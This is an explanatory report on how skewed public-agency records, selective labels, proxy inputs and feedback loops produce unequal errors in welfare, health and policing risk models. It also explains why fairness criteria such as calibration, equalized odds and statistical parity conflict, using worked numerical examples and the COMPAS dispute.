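# Bias from unrepresentative training data in public-sector AI, and the limits of technical debiasing

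## What a public agency's model learns from, and how its fairness is measured

Many public agencies now use the files they keep on people they deal with to make predictions. A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. Welfare offices use such models to choose which claims to check, and colleges use them to find students who may drop out. Here, bias means that a model's errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. One source of bias is the training data, the past cases from which the model learns. If these cases cover a group thinly, or reflect whom officials chose to investigate, the model can repeat the pattern. Debiasing means making technical changes to the data, the training or the outputs to try to reduce differences between groups.

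### From old files to a flag

In an invented city that pays welfare benefits, caseworkers have for years read every application and passed the doubtful ones to an investigator, who closed each file with a finding of error or no error. The city now wants software to do the first reading. It gathers 5,000 closed investigations as training data. The finding in each file is the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The inputs are facts the city already holds when someone applies, such as income, savings, housing and earlier spells on benefit. Training adjusts the model's formula until its predictions from these inputs match the findings as closely as possible across the 5,000 files.

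The software then gives each new application a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the chance that an investigation would find an error. The city picks a threshold, say 0.6, and the software flags every application that scores above it. Flagged applications go to a caseworker, who either drops the matter or opens an investigation, so a flag alone does not determine what the applicant is paid.

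Amsterdam built a very similar system called Smart Check. It used 15 inputs and a threshold of 0.56, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a group of journalists who obtained the city's code and test results. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, describes the steps staff carried out. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and someone in the income department made the decision. Staff could also send an unflagged application to the investigators.

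The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model that works on the same principle, with a different human check. It screens requests for advances on the first payment of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. The department's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how the model learns from the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that a new one is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee who sees no score and does not know that a model picked the case. The department mixes in requests from a control group so that a referral alone gives the employee no reason for suspicion.

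In a written answer of 22 October 2026, which appears in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the same department said that it does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with its use of the advances model, which refers requests to an employee for review before payment. Critics who count flags and ministers who count investigations may therefore give different accounts that are both correct.

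It is harder to say how much human review corrects the model's errors. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. A wrong flag therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, but the person may already have been investigated by the time someone notices the error.

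### Why agency files are not a sample

A statistician who wanted to know how often applications contain errors would check a random sample of applicants. The invented city instead has files on the people its caseworkers found doubtful. *Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (David Hand, 2018) calls administrative records "data exhaust", what is left over after an organisation has used the data to run itself. Such records are typically not random samples, and they may not represent the population that an analyst wants to describe. Hand's example is crime in England and Wales, where a household survey and police records sometimes show opposite trends because they define and collect different things.

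*What is administrative data?*, by ADR UK, a research partnership that opens government data to researchers, points out that administrative records include everyone who comes into contact with a public service. Surveys, by contrast, depend on people agreeing to take part and can miss certain groups. ADR UK's *getting started with administrative data* adds that the large number of records can help with groups that are otherwise underrepresented. But people who never approach the service are still missing, and a fraud model usually learns from a much narrower set, the cases that somebody investigated.

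Whether training data is representative depends on the target population, the people to whom the agency will apply the model. For the invented city, that means everyone who applies next year. A group is underrepresented if its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the target population. The mix of outcomes can also differ. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases in Amsterdam were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged around 7 percent of the beneficiary population.

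Labels need the same scrutiny as coverage. *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter by Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani on models for public policy, describes a study meant to predict new crimes that has data only on new arrests. Where police watch one group more closely, arrests overstate that group's offending relative to others. This is label bias, in which the recorded outcome is less accurate for one group than for another. The city's label has a similar weakness, since "error found" depends partly on how hard an investigator looked.

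A model can still be biased when group membership is left out of its inputs, because other inputs can act as proxies, meaning that they are correlated with group membership. A postcode, for example, is a proxy for ethnicity where ethnic groups live in different districts. None of the 15 inputs to Amsterdam's model recorded gender or racial background, but the designers knew that some might be correlated with them.

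The law partly determines which groups an agency must compare. A protected characteristic is an attribute on which the law forbids discrimination. Britain's Equality Act 2010 lists nine: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Public bodies do not always agree on what each characteristic covers. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model, treats nationality as unprotected. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), an Alan Turing Institute workbook for British civil servants, lists nationality under race. A gap between UK nationals and others therefore looks like possible race discrimination under the workbook's classification, but only an operational finding under DWP's.

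### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose 1,000 people from one group apply to the invented city, and 100 of their applications contain an error that warrants a flag. The group's true base rate is then 10%, but the recorded base rate in the city's files could be quite different.

| | Application contains an error | Application is in order | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
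| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A "positive" is a flag, so the 180 people in the top row whose applications were in order are false positives. The 40 whose errors went unnoticed are missed cases, or false negatives. Five measures follow from the table, and each corresponds to a complaint a particular person might make.

- The flag rate is 240 out of 1,000, or 24%. Any member of the group, honest or not, might ask why the city picks out people like them more often than others.
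- The false positive rate is 180 out of 900, or 20%. This concerns the applicant who did everything right and wants to know whether an equally honest person from another group ran a smaller risk.
- The false discovery rate is 180 out of 240, or 75%. Here the complaint comes from someone who already has a flag: "when your system picks one of us, it is usually wrong". The remaining 25% is the model's precision.
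- The false positive share is 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. A community organisation might use it to ask how much needless suspicion its members bear as a whole.
- Recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. In a fraud check, a taxpayer might object to the 40 missed errors. Where a flag brings help, the objection comes from the person who needed it and heard nothing.

The same 180 people are counted in three of these measures, each with a different denominator, so "the model is wrong 20% of the time" and "the model is wrong 75% of the time" can both describe one system. Both figures are also compatible with a useful model. Checking this group at random would find an error in 10% of cases, while checking the people the model flags finds one in 25%. Agencies tend to quote this last comparison. DWP says its model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group. That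 claim concerns efficiency and does not show how the wrong flags are distributed across different groups.

The false positive rate and the false positive share are easy to confuse. If 400 applications in another group of 1,000 contain errors and the model again wrongly flags 180 people, the false positive share is 18% in both groups. But only 600 people in the new group filed a correct application, so their risk of being wrongly flagged is 30%, compared with 20% in the first group.

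A fairness criterion specifies which of these quantities must be equal across groups. Statistical parity requires equal flag rates. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates and equal recall. Calibration requires that a given score, such as 0.7, mean the same probability of an error whichever group the applicant belongs to. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot meet all three criteria at once.

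All the counts depend on the threshold. If the city raised it enough to flag only 100 people, 40 of the flags might be correct and 60 wrong. With the same model, the false positive rate would then drop from 20% to about 7%, and recall from 60% to 40%. Gaps between groups also depend on the threshold. In one project that Rodolfa and colleagues describe in their textbook chapter, false discovery rates differed widely by age and race among the 150 people with the highest scores, but much less among the top 1,000.

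In practice, the bottom row of the table is the hard one to fill in. A city that investigates only flagged applications knows that 760 people had no flag, but not how they divide into 40 and 720. It can work out the flag rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share, but not the false positive rate or recall unless it also checks some unflagged people, ideally at random. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when outcomes are known only for the people officials chose to check. The two measures in DWP's assessment don't need the bottom row. They are the proportion of requests that the model marks as high risk, which amounts to the flag rate, and the proportion of those that an employee confirms as fraudulent, which amounts to precision.

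Even the top row depends on judgement, because the agency treats its own staff's conclusion about an application as the truth. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

### When a flag is a burden and when it is a benefit

An Amsterdam investigator could demand an applicant's bank statements, summon them to a meeting and visit their home. For someone who has done nothing wrong, the investigation itself is the harm, even if they eventually receive the benefit. The burden of being flagged varies a good deal. DWP reports that flagged advances approved by an employee reach claimants a median of one day later than automatically approved ones. That is a small delay, but these claimants are asking for money to cover bills before their first benefit payment.

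Other agencies use the same technique to decide who gets help, and *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) describes this practice as growing. In Johnson County, Kansas, a model identifies people with a history of mental health needs who are likely to return to jail, and a crisis team contacts them. Roughly 8,000 people meet the criteria at any one time, but the team can reach only 100 a month, so its capacity sets the cutoff. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 100 people with the highest scores in the last year of test data, 82 went back to jail within a year. The harmful error here is missing a person who needs help.

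In their textbook chapter, Rodolfa and colleagues recommend measures based on false positives for punitive uses and measures based on missed cases for assistive uses. Where a programme can serve only a small fraction of those in need, they prefer to compare recall, the share of people in need who are reached. If a service reaches 4% of the people in need in one group and 2% in another, the shares it misses, 96% and 98%, look nearly the same, yet people in need in the first group are twice as likely to get help. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) recommends more generally that agencies choose the measure that tracks the error most harmful to the people concerned, which in medical diagnosis may well be the missed case.

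Few services are purely one or the other. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied a model of the kind colleges use to direct advisers towards students at risk of not finishing. They describe two hypothetical students. One is managing well but gets a flag, which takes up a scarce advising slot and feels to her like a verdict that she does not belong. The other is struggling in his third language, but the model scores him as likely to succeed, so he appears on no list. Missing him is probably the worse error, but flagging her does harm too. The meaning of "false positive" also depends on which prediction counts as positive. In this paper it is a prediction of success, so a "false positive" is the struggling student whom nobody contacts, a missed case in the table above.

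### What different kinds of evidence can answer

A mathematical argument can establish what must happen to error rates for every model that meets its stated conditions. Data are needed to determine whether a given agency meets those conditions and how large the effect is. Experimenters can isolate a cause by removing or relabeling some of the training cases, retraining the model and comparing the errors, although they choose how severe the distortion is. Applying a debiasing method to old public records tests whether it would have narrowed a gap in those records, but any faults in the labels remain. Only a field trial can show what happens when new applications arrive and staff act on the flags.

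Official audits such as DWP's describe systems already in use, within the limits of the agency's data on its claimants. Laboratory tests of facial recognition have the advantage that testers know who is in each photograph, so they can count missed matches as well as false ones, but these tests don't cover how police officers treat a match. Interviews and surveys can show how a wrong flag affects the person who gets it and whether people subject to the system accept the agency's chosen fairness criterion, though they cannot measure error rates.

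## Theory: how skewed records produce unequal errors

An agency's records can lead to unequal errors in several ways, and fixing one can leave the others in place. The records may contain too few cases from a group, or cases that no longer resemble the people the agency deals with. Officials may have checked one group more often than another. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for what the agency wants to know. Even when group membership is left out of the model, other inputs correlated with it can carry these distortions into the predictions for that group. If the agency uses the predictions to choose whom to check next, the distortions can grow.

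Theory can show that each route is possible, and often the direction of its effect, but not how large the effect is in a given agency. Experiments such as those in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measure the effects under controlled conditions.

### Too few cases from one group

Training selects the formula with the smallest total mismatch across all the files, so a group that supplies 4% of the files has about 4% of the influence on the result. This does no harm if the same pattern holds for everyone. But suppose a large bank balance usually points to undeclared income, while in one small community it often belongs to a savings club whose members take turns holding the money. The formula will fit the majority's pattern, and members of the community will be wrongly flagged more often.

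Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for how much more data would help. It describes a group's prediction error as approximately

a / m^p + b / n^q + δ

In this formula, m is the number of training cases from the group and n is the number from all groups together. Each group has its own constants, which an analyst estimates by training the model on samples that vary in size and group mix. The first term is error that only the group's own cases can reduce, and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks. The second is error that cases from any group can reduce, because some patterns are common to all groups. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however large m and n become. The law is approximate and may not fit every model.

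Suppose a and b are 1, p and q are ½, and δ is 0.10 for both groups, and a city has 10,000 files, 400 of them from the smaller group. That group's error is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.10, or 16%, while the larger group's is about 12%. If the city replaced 1,200 of the larger group's files with files from the smaller group, the smaller group's error would fall to 13.5%. The larger group's error would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because it would still have 8,400 files.

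With these numbers, if the smaller group makes up 4% of the population, the average error for the whole population is lowest when that group supplies about 11% of the files. So even an agency that cared only about overall accuracy would have reason to collect extra cases from small groups. Rolf and colleagues likewise concluded that diverse training data helps meet objectives for the whole population as well as for subgroups.

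But if the city collected a hundred times as many files in the original proportions, the smaller group's error would still be 10.6%. Two applicants can have identical entries for income, savings and housing, although only one made a mistake. More files would give a better estimate of how often applicants with those entries make mistakes, but the model still couldn't distinguish between these two. Part of the remaining error may also come from a type of formula too simple for the pattern. Reducing the remaining error requires a new input or a different kind of model.

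The floor on error can also differ between groups. Payroll data may describe salaried employees well but poorly describe people with irregular cash work. Error rates would then differ even if both groups had the same number of files.

A group's share of the training data matters much more in some cases than in others. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that an underrepresented group always benefits from more data. It links the benefit to how clearly the groups separate in the model's internal representation. This is plausible because when a model represents two groups similarly, training on cases from one can also improve its predictions for the other. The paper warns that agencies could misuse this finding as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

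### Files that describe a different population

A group can have many files in the training data that still don't match the cases the model will be used on. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of mismatch in *Bridging the gap*, a review of prediction in the public sector. The first is a change in the mix of people, for instance when an agency trains a model in one region and uses it in another. The second, which is harder to deal with, is a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. If a city simplified its reporting rules for the self-employed, entries that used to signal an error might become normal. The old model would keep flagging self-employed people for those entries, so any group with many self-employed members would be wrongly flagged more often.

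Amsterdam's training set, where cases worth investigating were much more common than among beneficiaries generally, had a gap of its own.

Sometimes the agency's earlier help creates the mismatch. Suppose an employment office has long given one group of job seekers priority for training, and the training works. The files then show members of this group finding jobs, and a model trained on them scores the group as low-risk. If the office uses these scores to reassign the training, it may withdraw the help that kept the risk low. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues explain that, to avoid this, the office would have to estimate what would have happened without the training. That requires records of who received what help, and agencies often lack these.

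### Outcomes known only for the people officials checked

Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. Officials check 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B, choosing at random within each group. They find 20 errors in A and 40 in B. If the agency counts everyone it did not check as clean, its records show an error rate of 2% in Group A and 4% in Group B. A model that learns from these records will treat B as twice as risky, although both groups have the same true error rate.

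Balancing the groups does not help, and in this example they are already the same size. Suppose B had only 500 members, checked at the same rate, with 20 recorded errors. Copying every file once would double the group to 1,000 and the recorded errors to 40, so the recorded error rate would still be 4%.

An analyst can correct the skew by using only the people officials checked. Among them, the error rate is 10% in both groups (20 out of 200 in Group A and 40 out of 400 in Group B). Alternatively, the analyst can count each checked person in A as five people and each checked person in B as two and a half, which gives 100 errors per group. Both corrections work because officials chose whom to check at random within each group.

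In practice, officials mostly check people who look doubtful, often for reasons that aren't recorded in their file, such as a hesitant answer at the counter. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each group look doubtful. Of these, 30% have made an error, compared with 5% of the other 800, so the true rate is still 10%. Officials check only the 200 doubtful people in Group A, but in Group B they also check another 200 people at random.

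| How officials chose | Group | People checked | Errors found | Errors as share of everyone | Errors as share of those checked |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At random | A | 200 | 20 | 2% | 10% |
| At random | B | 400 | 40 | 4% | 10% |
| On suspicion | A | 200 | 60 | 6% | 30% |
| On suspicion | B | 400 | 70 | 7% | 17.5% |

Using only the checked cases now makes Group A look much riskier than Group B. The extra checks in B reached many people who had given no reason for suspicion, which lowered the error rate among B's checked cases. Counting unchecked people as clean still makes B look riskier, though by less than before.

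Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a general version of this result for police searches. In their model, an officer estimates the chance that a pedestrian is carrying contraband, partly from behaviour that the data don't record, and searches anyone above a cutoff. A biased officer uses a lower cutoff for African Americans. As that cutoff falls, the African Americans in the search records are less suspicious on average, so a model trained on those searches assigns the group a lower risk. They call this "bias reversal". Biased data produce the familiar biased model if the model learns to predict the officer's decision to search, or if the analyst assumes that people the police did not search were carrying nothing.

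Bias reversal is not a safeguard, however. In the example above, the 30% figure for Group A is as false as the 4% figure for Group B was, and it would cause members of Group A to be flagged when the true rates do not justify it. The proof also assumes that search results are recorded correctly, so it would not cover an officer who plants evidence on one group or overlooks it in another.

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain why standard statistical corrections for non-random samples often fail here, even when the files contain everything the officials saw. Weighting can make one checked person count as five similar people, but it cannot represent a kind of applicant whom nobody ever checks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains precise error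 rates only if every kind of person has some chance of being checked and officials' choices are as good as random once the recorded facts are taken into account. Where officials act on information missing from the files, the data may only narrow the error rates to a range.

Differences between officials can also help estimate a model's error rates. If cases reach strict and lenient caseworkers more or less by chance, some of the people a lenient caseworker doesn't investigate will resemble people a strict colleague does. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out when such comparisons are enough to recover those rates. An agency that sends its hardest cases to its most experienced investigators couldn't use this method directly.

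### A recorded outcome that stands in for another

In all these examples, officials who looked at a case recorded the truth about it. The best-known study of what happens when the record differs from the truth comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. The aim was to find people with complex health needs, but the label was the patient's medical costs in the following year, which insurance claims record well and which usually rise with illness.

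The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The model was predicting costs, however, and its scores corresponded to almost the same costs in both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

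Both results hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and the demands of work or childcare, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors. The model predicted spending accurately, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its scores were well calibrated for cost but not for health, and an audit that compared scores with costs would have found little wrong.

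To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model was trained to predict total costs, and 26.7% when it was trained to predict chronic conditions. This gap is smaller than the one in the simulation, but it comes from models that could be built in practice. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at predicting spending, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

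Doctors' judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled people at random within each band of scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training process, the new label cut their measure of bias by 84%. This technical fix was possible because health records contained diagnoses and laboratory results, which were closer to the real target than costs were.

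Public agencies may have no such record. Dinh (2021), in *Understanding the mechanism of racial bias in predictive risk models*, describes an American child welfare model that scores newborns so that an agency can offer support to their families. The agency wanted to prevent abuse and neglect but had no readily usable training data on these outcomes. The designers therefore had the model predict placement in foster care by age three, which they could also predict more accurately than the alternatives. But the authorities decide which children are placed. If they overlook abuse in some families or remove children too readily from others, the model can predict placement very well and still misjudge the danger to the child.

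Collecting more files will not correct a flawed label. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend testing the label against outside evidence. They cite a child welfare model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose scores researchers compared with injuries in hospital records. Even a modest change to what a model predicts can matter. They also report a finding from work on American tax audits that predicting the amount of misreported income, rather than the probability of misreporting, spread audits much more equitably across income levels.

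*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) points out that records of service use reflect access as well as demand, so a neighbourhood without a nearby office may look like one that needs little help.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* separates random mistakes in the label from systematic ones. Random mistakes increase the amount of data a model needs and raise its measured error, even if its real performance hasn't suffered. Systematic mistakes, such as underdiagnosis in one group, can make a model look fair when it is not. They also undermine corrections that rely on the label. In simulations of lending in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), fairness constraints that used the biased label failed to remove the disparities.

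### Inputs that carry group membership

Neither the health-cost model nor the child welfare model used race, but a model can still reproduce a distortion in a group's labels through proxies. Suppose a model is trained on the records with error rates of 2% for Group A and 4% for Group B, and its only input is which half of the city an applicant lives in. The north has 800 members of Group B and 200 of Group A, and the south has 200 of Group B and 800 of Group A. The recorded error rate is then 3.6% in the north and 2.4% in the south. If the model assigns these rates as scores, Group B averages about 3.4% and Group A about 2.6%.

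So the false difference between the groups shrinks from 2 percentage points to about 0.7. Adding other inputs that differ between the groups, such as family size or type of housing, could widen it again. The 200 members of Group A who live in the north also get the higher score, because of how officials treated their neighbours.

District causes this harm only because the labels are skewed. If the records showed the true rate of 10% everywhere, district would not help predict errors. An input that is useless for predicting real errors may be very useful for predicting recorded ones, and training will then keep it. This contradicts a common view among model builders, described in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, that extra inputs can only help because training discards the useless ones.

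Vendors have nevertheless presented the absence of race data as a protection. The company behind PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will occur, said that leaving race out "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" associated with other policing models (The Markup, 2021). PredPol became the main example of another problem, in which a model's predictions shape the records it later learns from.

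### When the model decides who is checked next

PredPol borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes. It assumed each crime raised the chance of another nearby, by an amount that decreased over time. Police patrolled the areas with the highest predicted crime, and the crimes they discovered there went into the data for later predictions.

In 2016, Kristian Lum of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) and William Isaac applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with estimates of where drug users lived, drawn from public health data. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When simulated patrols added the crimes they found to the records, the algorithm kept sending police back to the same places, and its predictions moved further from the estimated pattern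 of drug use. Lum presented this in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) as a way software may amplify biases already present in criminal justice. The Markup notes that the study did not involve any predictions PredPol had issued to a police force.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing mathematically as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows which of two areas the crime occurred in. Every day an officer draws a ball, visits the area matching its colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

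When the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run mix of colours depends on the starting balls and on luck, so nobody can tell from the records that the areas are alike. When the rates differ at all, for example 10% and 11%, the officer eventually visits only the area with 11%. If the urn starts with equal numbers, 52.4% of new balls will at first come from that area, which is its correct share of crime. But once its balls make up 52.4% of the urn, the area also receives 52.4% of the visits and supplies 54.8% of the new balls, because the difference in crime rates now affects both how often the officer visits and how much crime the officer finds per visit.

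This theorem describes the urn's eventual state, but not how long it takes to get there. On the urn's average path from an equal start, the 11% area would hold nine-tenths of the balls only after its own count had grown about 31-billion-fold. The process runs faster if crime rates differ more, or if the model discards old records, as PredPol did. In simulations that used Oakland figures and gradually removed old balls, the urn converged on sending every patrol to the area with the most recorded crime. When that area was compared with the one that had the second-most, its correct share of patrols was 56.7%.

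Crimes that residents report do not depend on where police patrol, and including them reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues therefore proposed discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in the other, the analyst drops 90% of the discoveries from the first and 10% from the second. This is close to the weighting that corrected the random checks of Groups A and B. In simulations, the method brought both the urn and PredPol's algorithm near the correct shares, although PredPol's results remained noisy.

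A welfare office creates the same loop if it investigates only the applications its model flags and then retrains on the findings. It could use a similar correction only if it also investigated some unflagged applications.

The correction assumes that reports and discoveries follow the true crime rate. Later work on Bogotá, which Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) review in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated predictions based on victims' reports instead of police discoveries. When reporting varied across districts, those where fewer victims came forward received fewer predicted hotspots than their actual crime warranted.

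A randomised trial in Los Angeles, published in 2018, found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did. But the analysts may have been biased too, and Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not track where patrols concentrated over longer use.

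Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Oakland's council voted to ban it in January 2021.

Semsar and colleagues used simulations of Baltimore to compare predictive policing with the older practice of sending patrols to places with many past crimes. Both methods produced feedback. Over 300 simulated days, predictive policing was on average fairer and more accurate, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking might reverse over a longer period. In some runs, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland study. The researchers recommend that each city run such simulations on its own records before adopting a system.

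## Theory: why fairness criteria conflict and who pays for the choice

Even with accurate labels and good data on every group, an agency may still have to choose among fairness criteria. When one group has the predicted outcome more often than another, no imperfect model can meet them all. Researchers proved this in 2016 and 2017, during a public dispute over a risk score that American courts use.

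### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Some judges see the score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida, with their arrests in the two years after scoring. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label, as Green (2021) recounts in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*. Northpointe replied that similar proportions of the Black and white defendants with that label went on to reoffend, so it meant the same thing for both races.

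Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and at cutoffs of 4 or higher its precision was similar for both races, but its false positive rates and recall differed between them across the range of cutoffs. Criminal history explained only some of this difference. After adjustment for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, Black defendants with no new arrest had 1.72 times the odds of a high-risk label that white defendants with no new arrest had.

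*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) points to a similar dispute in the 1960s and 1970s over educational and employment tests, in which researchers proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all hold at once.

### The theorems and the arithmetic behind them

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) set three fairness conditions for a risk score. The score must be calibrated within each group. The average score must also be the same across groups among people who have the outcome, and the same across groups among people who do not. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

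The proof needs little more than school algebra. In a group with base rate p, calibration makes the average score equal to p. If x is the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it, then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

With a base rate of 40%, x must be two-thirds of (1 − y). With a base rate of 20%, it must be a quarter of (1 − y). Both x and y can be the same in the two groups only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

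Chouldechova proved a matching result for yes-or-no flags. If base rates differ and precision is equal, the false positive rate and recall cannot both be equal, unless every flag is correct. This follows from counting. The number of correct flags in a group is its recall times the number of people who should be flagged. A false discovery rate of 40% means two wrong flags for every three correct ones, so multiplying the correct flags by two-thirds gives the wrong flags. Dividing those by the number of people who should not be flagged gives the false positive rate:

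false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × recall

Two new groups in the invented city, C and D, have 1,000 applicants each. In Group C, 40% of applications contain an error, compared with 20% in Group D. The model has 60% precision and 60% recall in both groups.

- In Group C, the false positive rate is (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6, or 26.7%.
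- In Group D, it is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6, or 10%.

An audit that measured only precision would show no difference between Groups C and D, but an applicant who did everything right is more than two and a half times as likely to be investigated in Group C as in Group D.

Suppose everyone the model flags has the same score, 0.6. The city can equalize the two rates by lowering Group C's to 10% or raising Group D's to 26.7%. To lower Group C's rate, it can remove the flags from 250 of the group's 400 flagged applicants, chosen at random. Precision stays at 60%, but recall in Group C falls to 22.5%. To raise Group D's rate without changing recall, it can ignore the scores of a randomly chosen third of the group and flag 60% of that third at random.

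| Rule | Group | Correct flags | Wrong flags | False positive rate | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same threshold for both | C | 240 | 160 | 26.7% | 60% | 60% |
| Same threshold for both | D | 120 | 80 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Fewer flags in C | C | 90 | 60 | 10% | 22.5% | 60% |
| Random flags in D | D | 120 | 213 | 26.7% | 60% | 36% |

Dropping flags in Group C spares 100 people who did nothing wrong from investigation, but it also lets 150 errors through. If a flag brought help instead of an investigation, those 150 would be people in need who no longer get help. Adding random flags in Group D meets equalized odds exactly, but it puts 133 more people who did nothing wrong under investigation and makes nobody in Group C better off.

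A model with finer scores could do better than a lottery, because the city could drop the least certain flags first. Even then, the model can miss many true cases. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, while keeping precision equal for both groups, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

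Chouldechova also showed that if every flag carries the same penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between the groups by that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. For example, if a flag delays payment by 30 days, the average delay for innocent applicants is 8 days in Group C and 3 days in Group D.

Equal flag rates also conflict with the other criteria. A group's flag rate is its base rate times recall, plus the remaining share of the group times the false positive rate. If two groups have the same recall and false positive rate, their flag rates differ by the gap in base rates times the difference between recall and the false positive rate. When base rates differ, this is zero only if people who should be flagged are no more likely to be flagged than anyone else. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that,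 when base rates differ, an agency that insists on both equal flag rates and equal error rates has to select people at random.

Smola and Smola proved more broadly that whenever the data of two groups differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another, even if base rates are equal. The violated criterion may compare something that nobody would consider unfair, but passing a checklist still cannot show that a model is fair in every respect.

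### What the theorems leave open

Going back to human judgement does not avoid the conflict. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues covers any way of assigning scores, so it also applies to a panel of caseworkers who estimate each applicant's risk.

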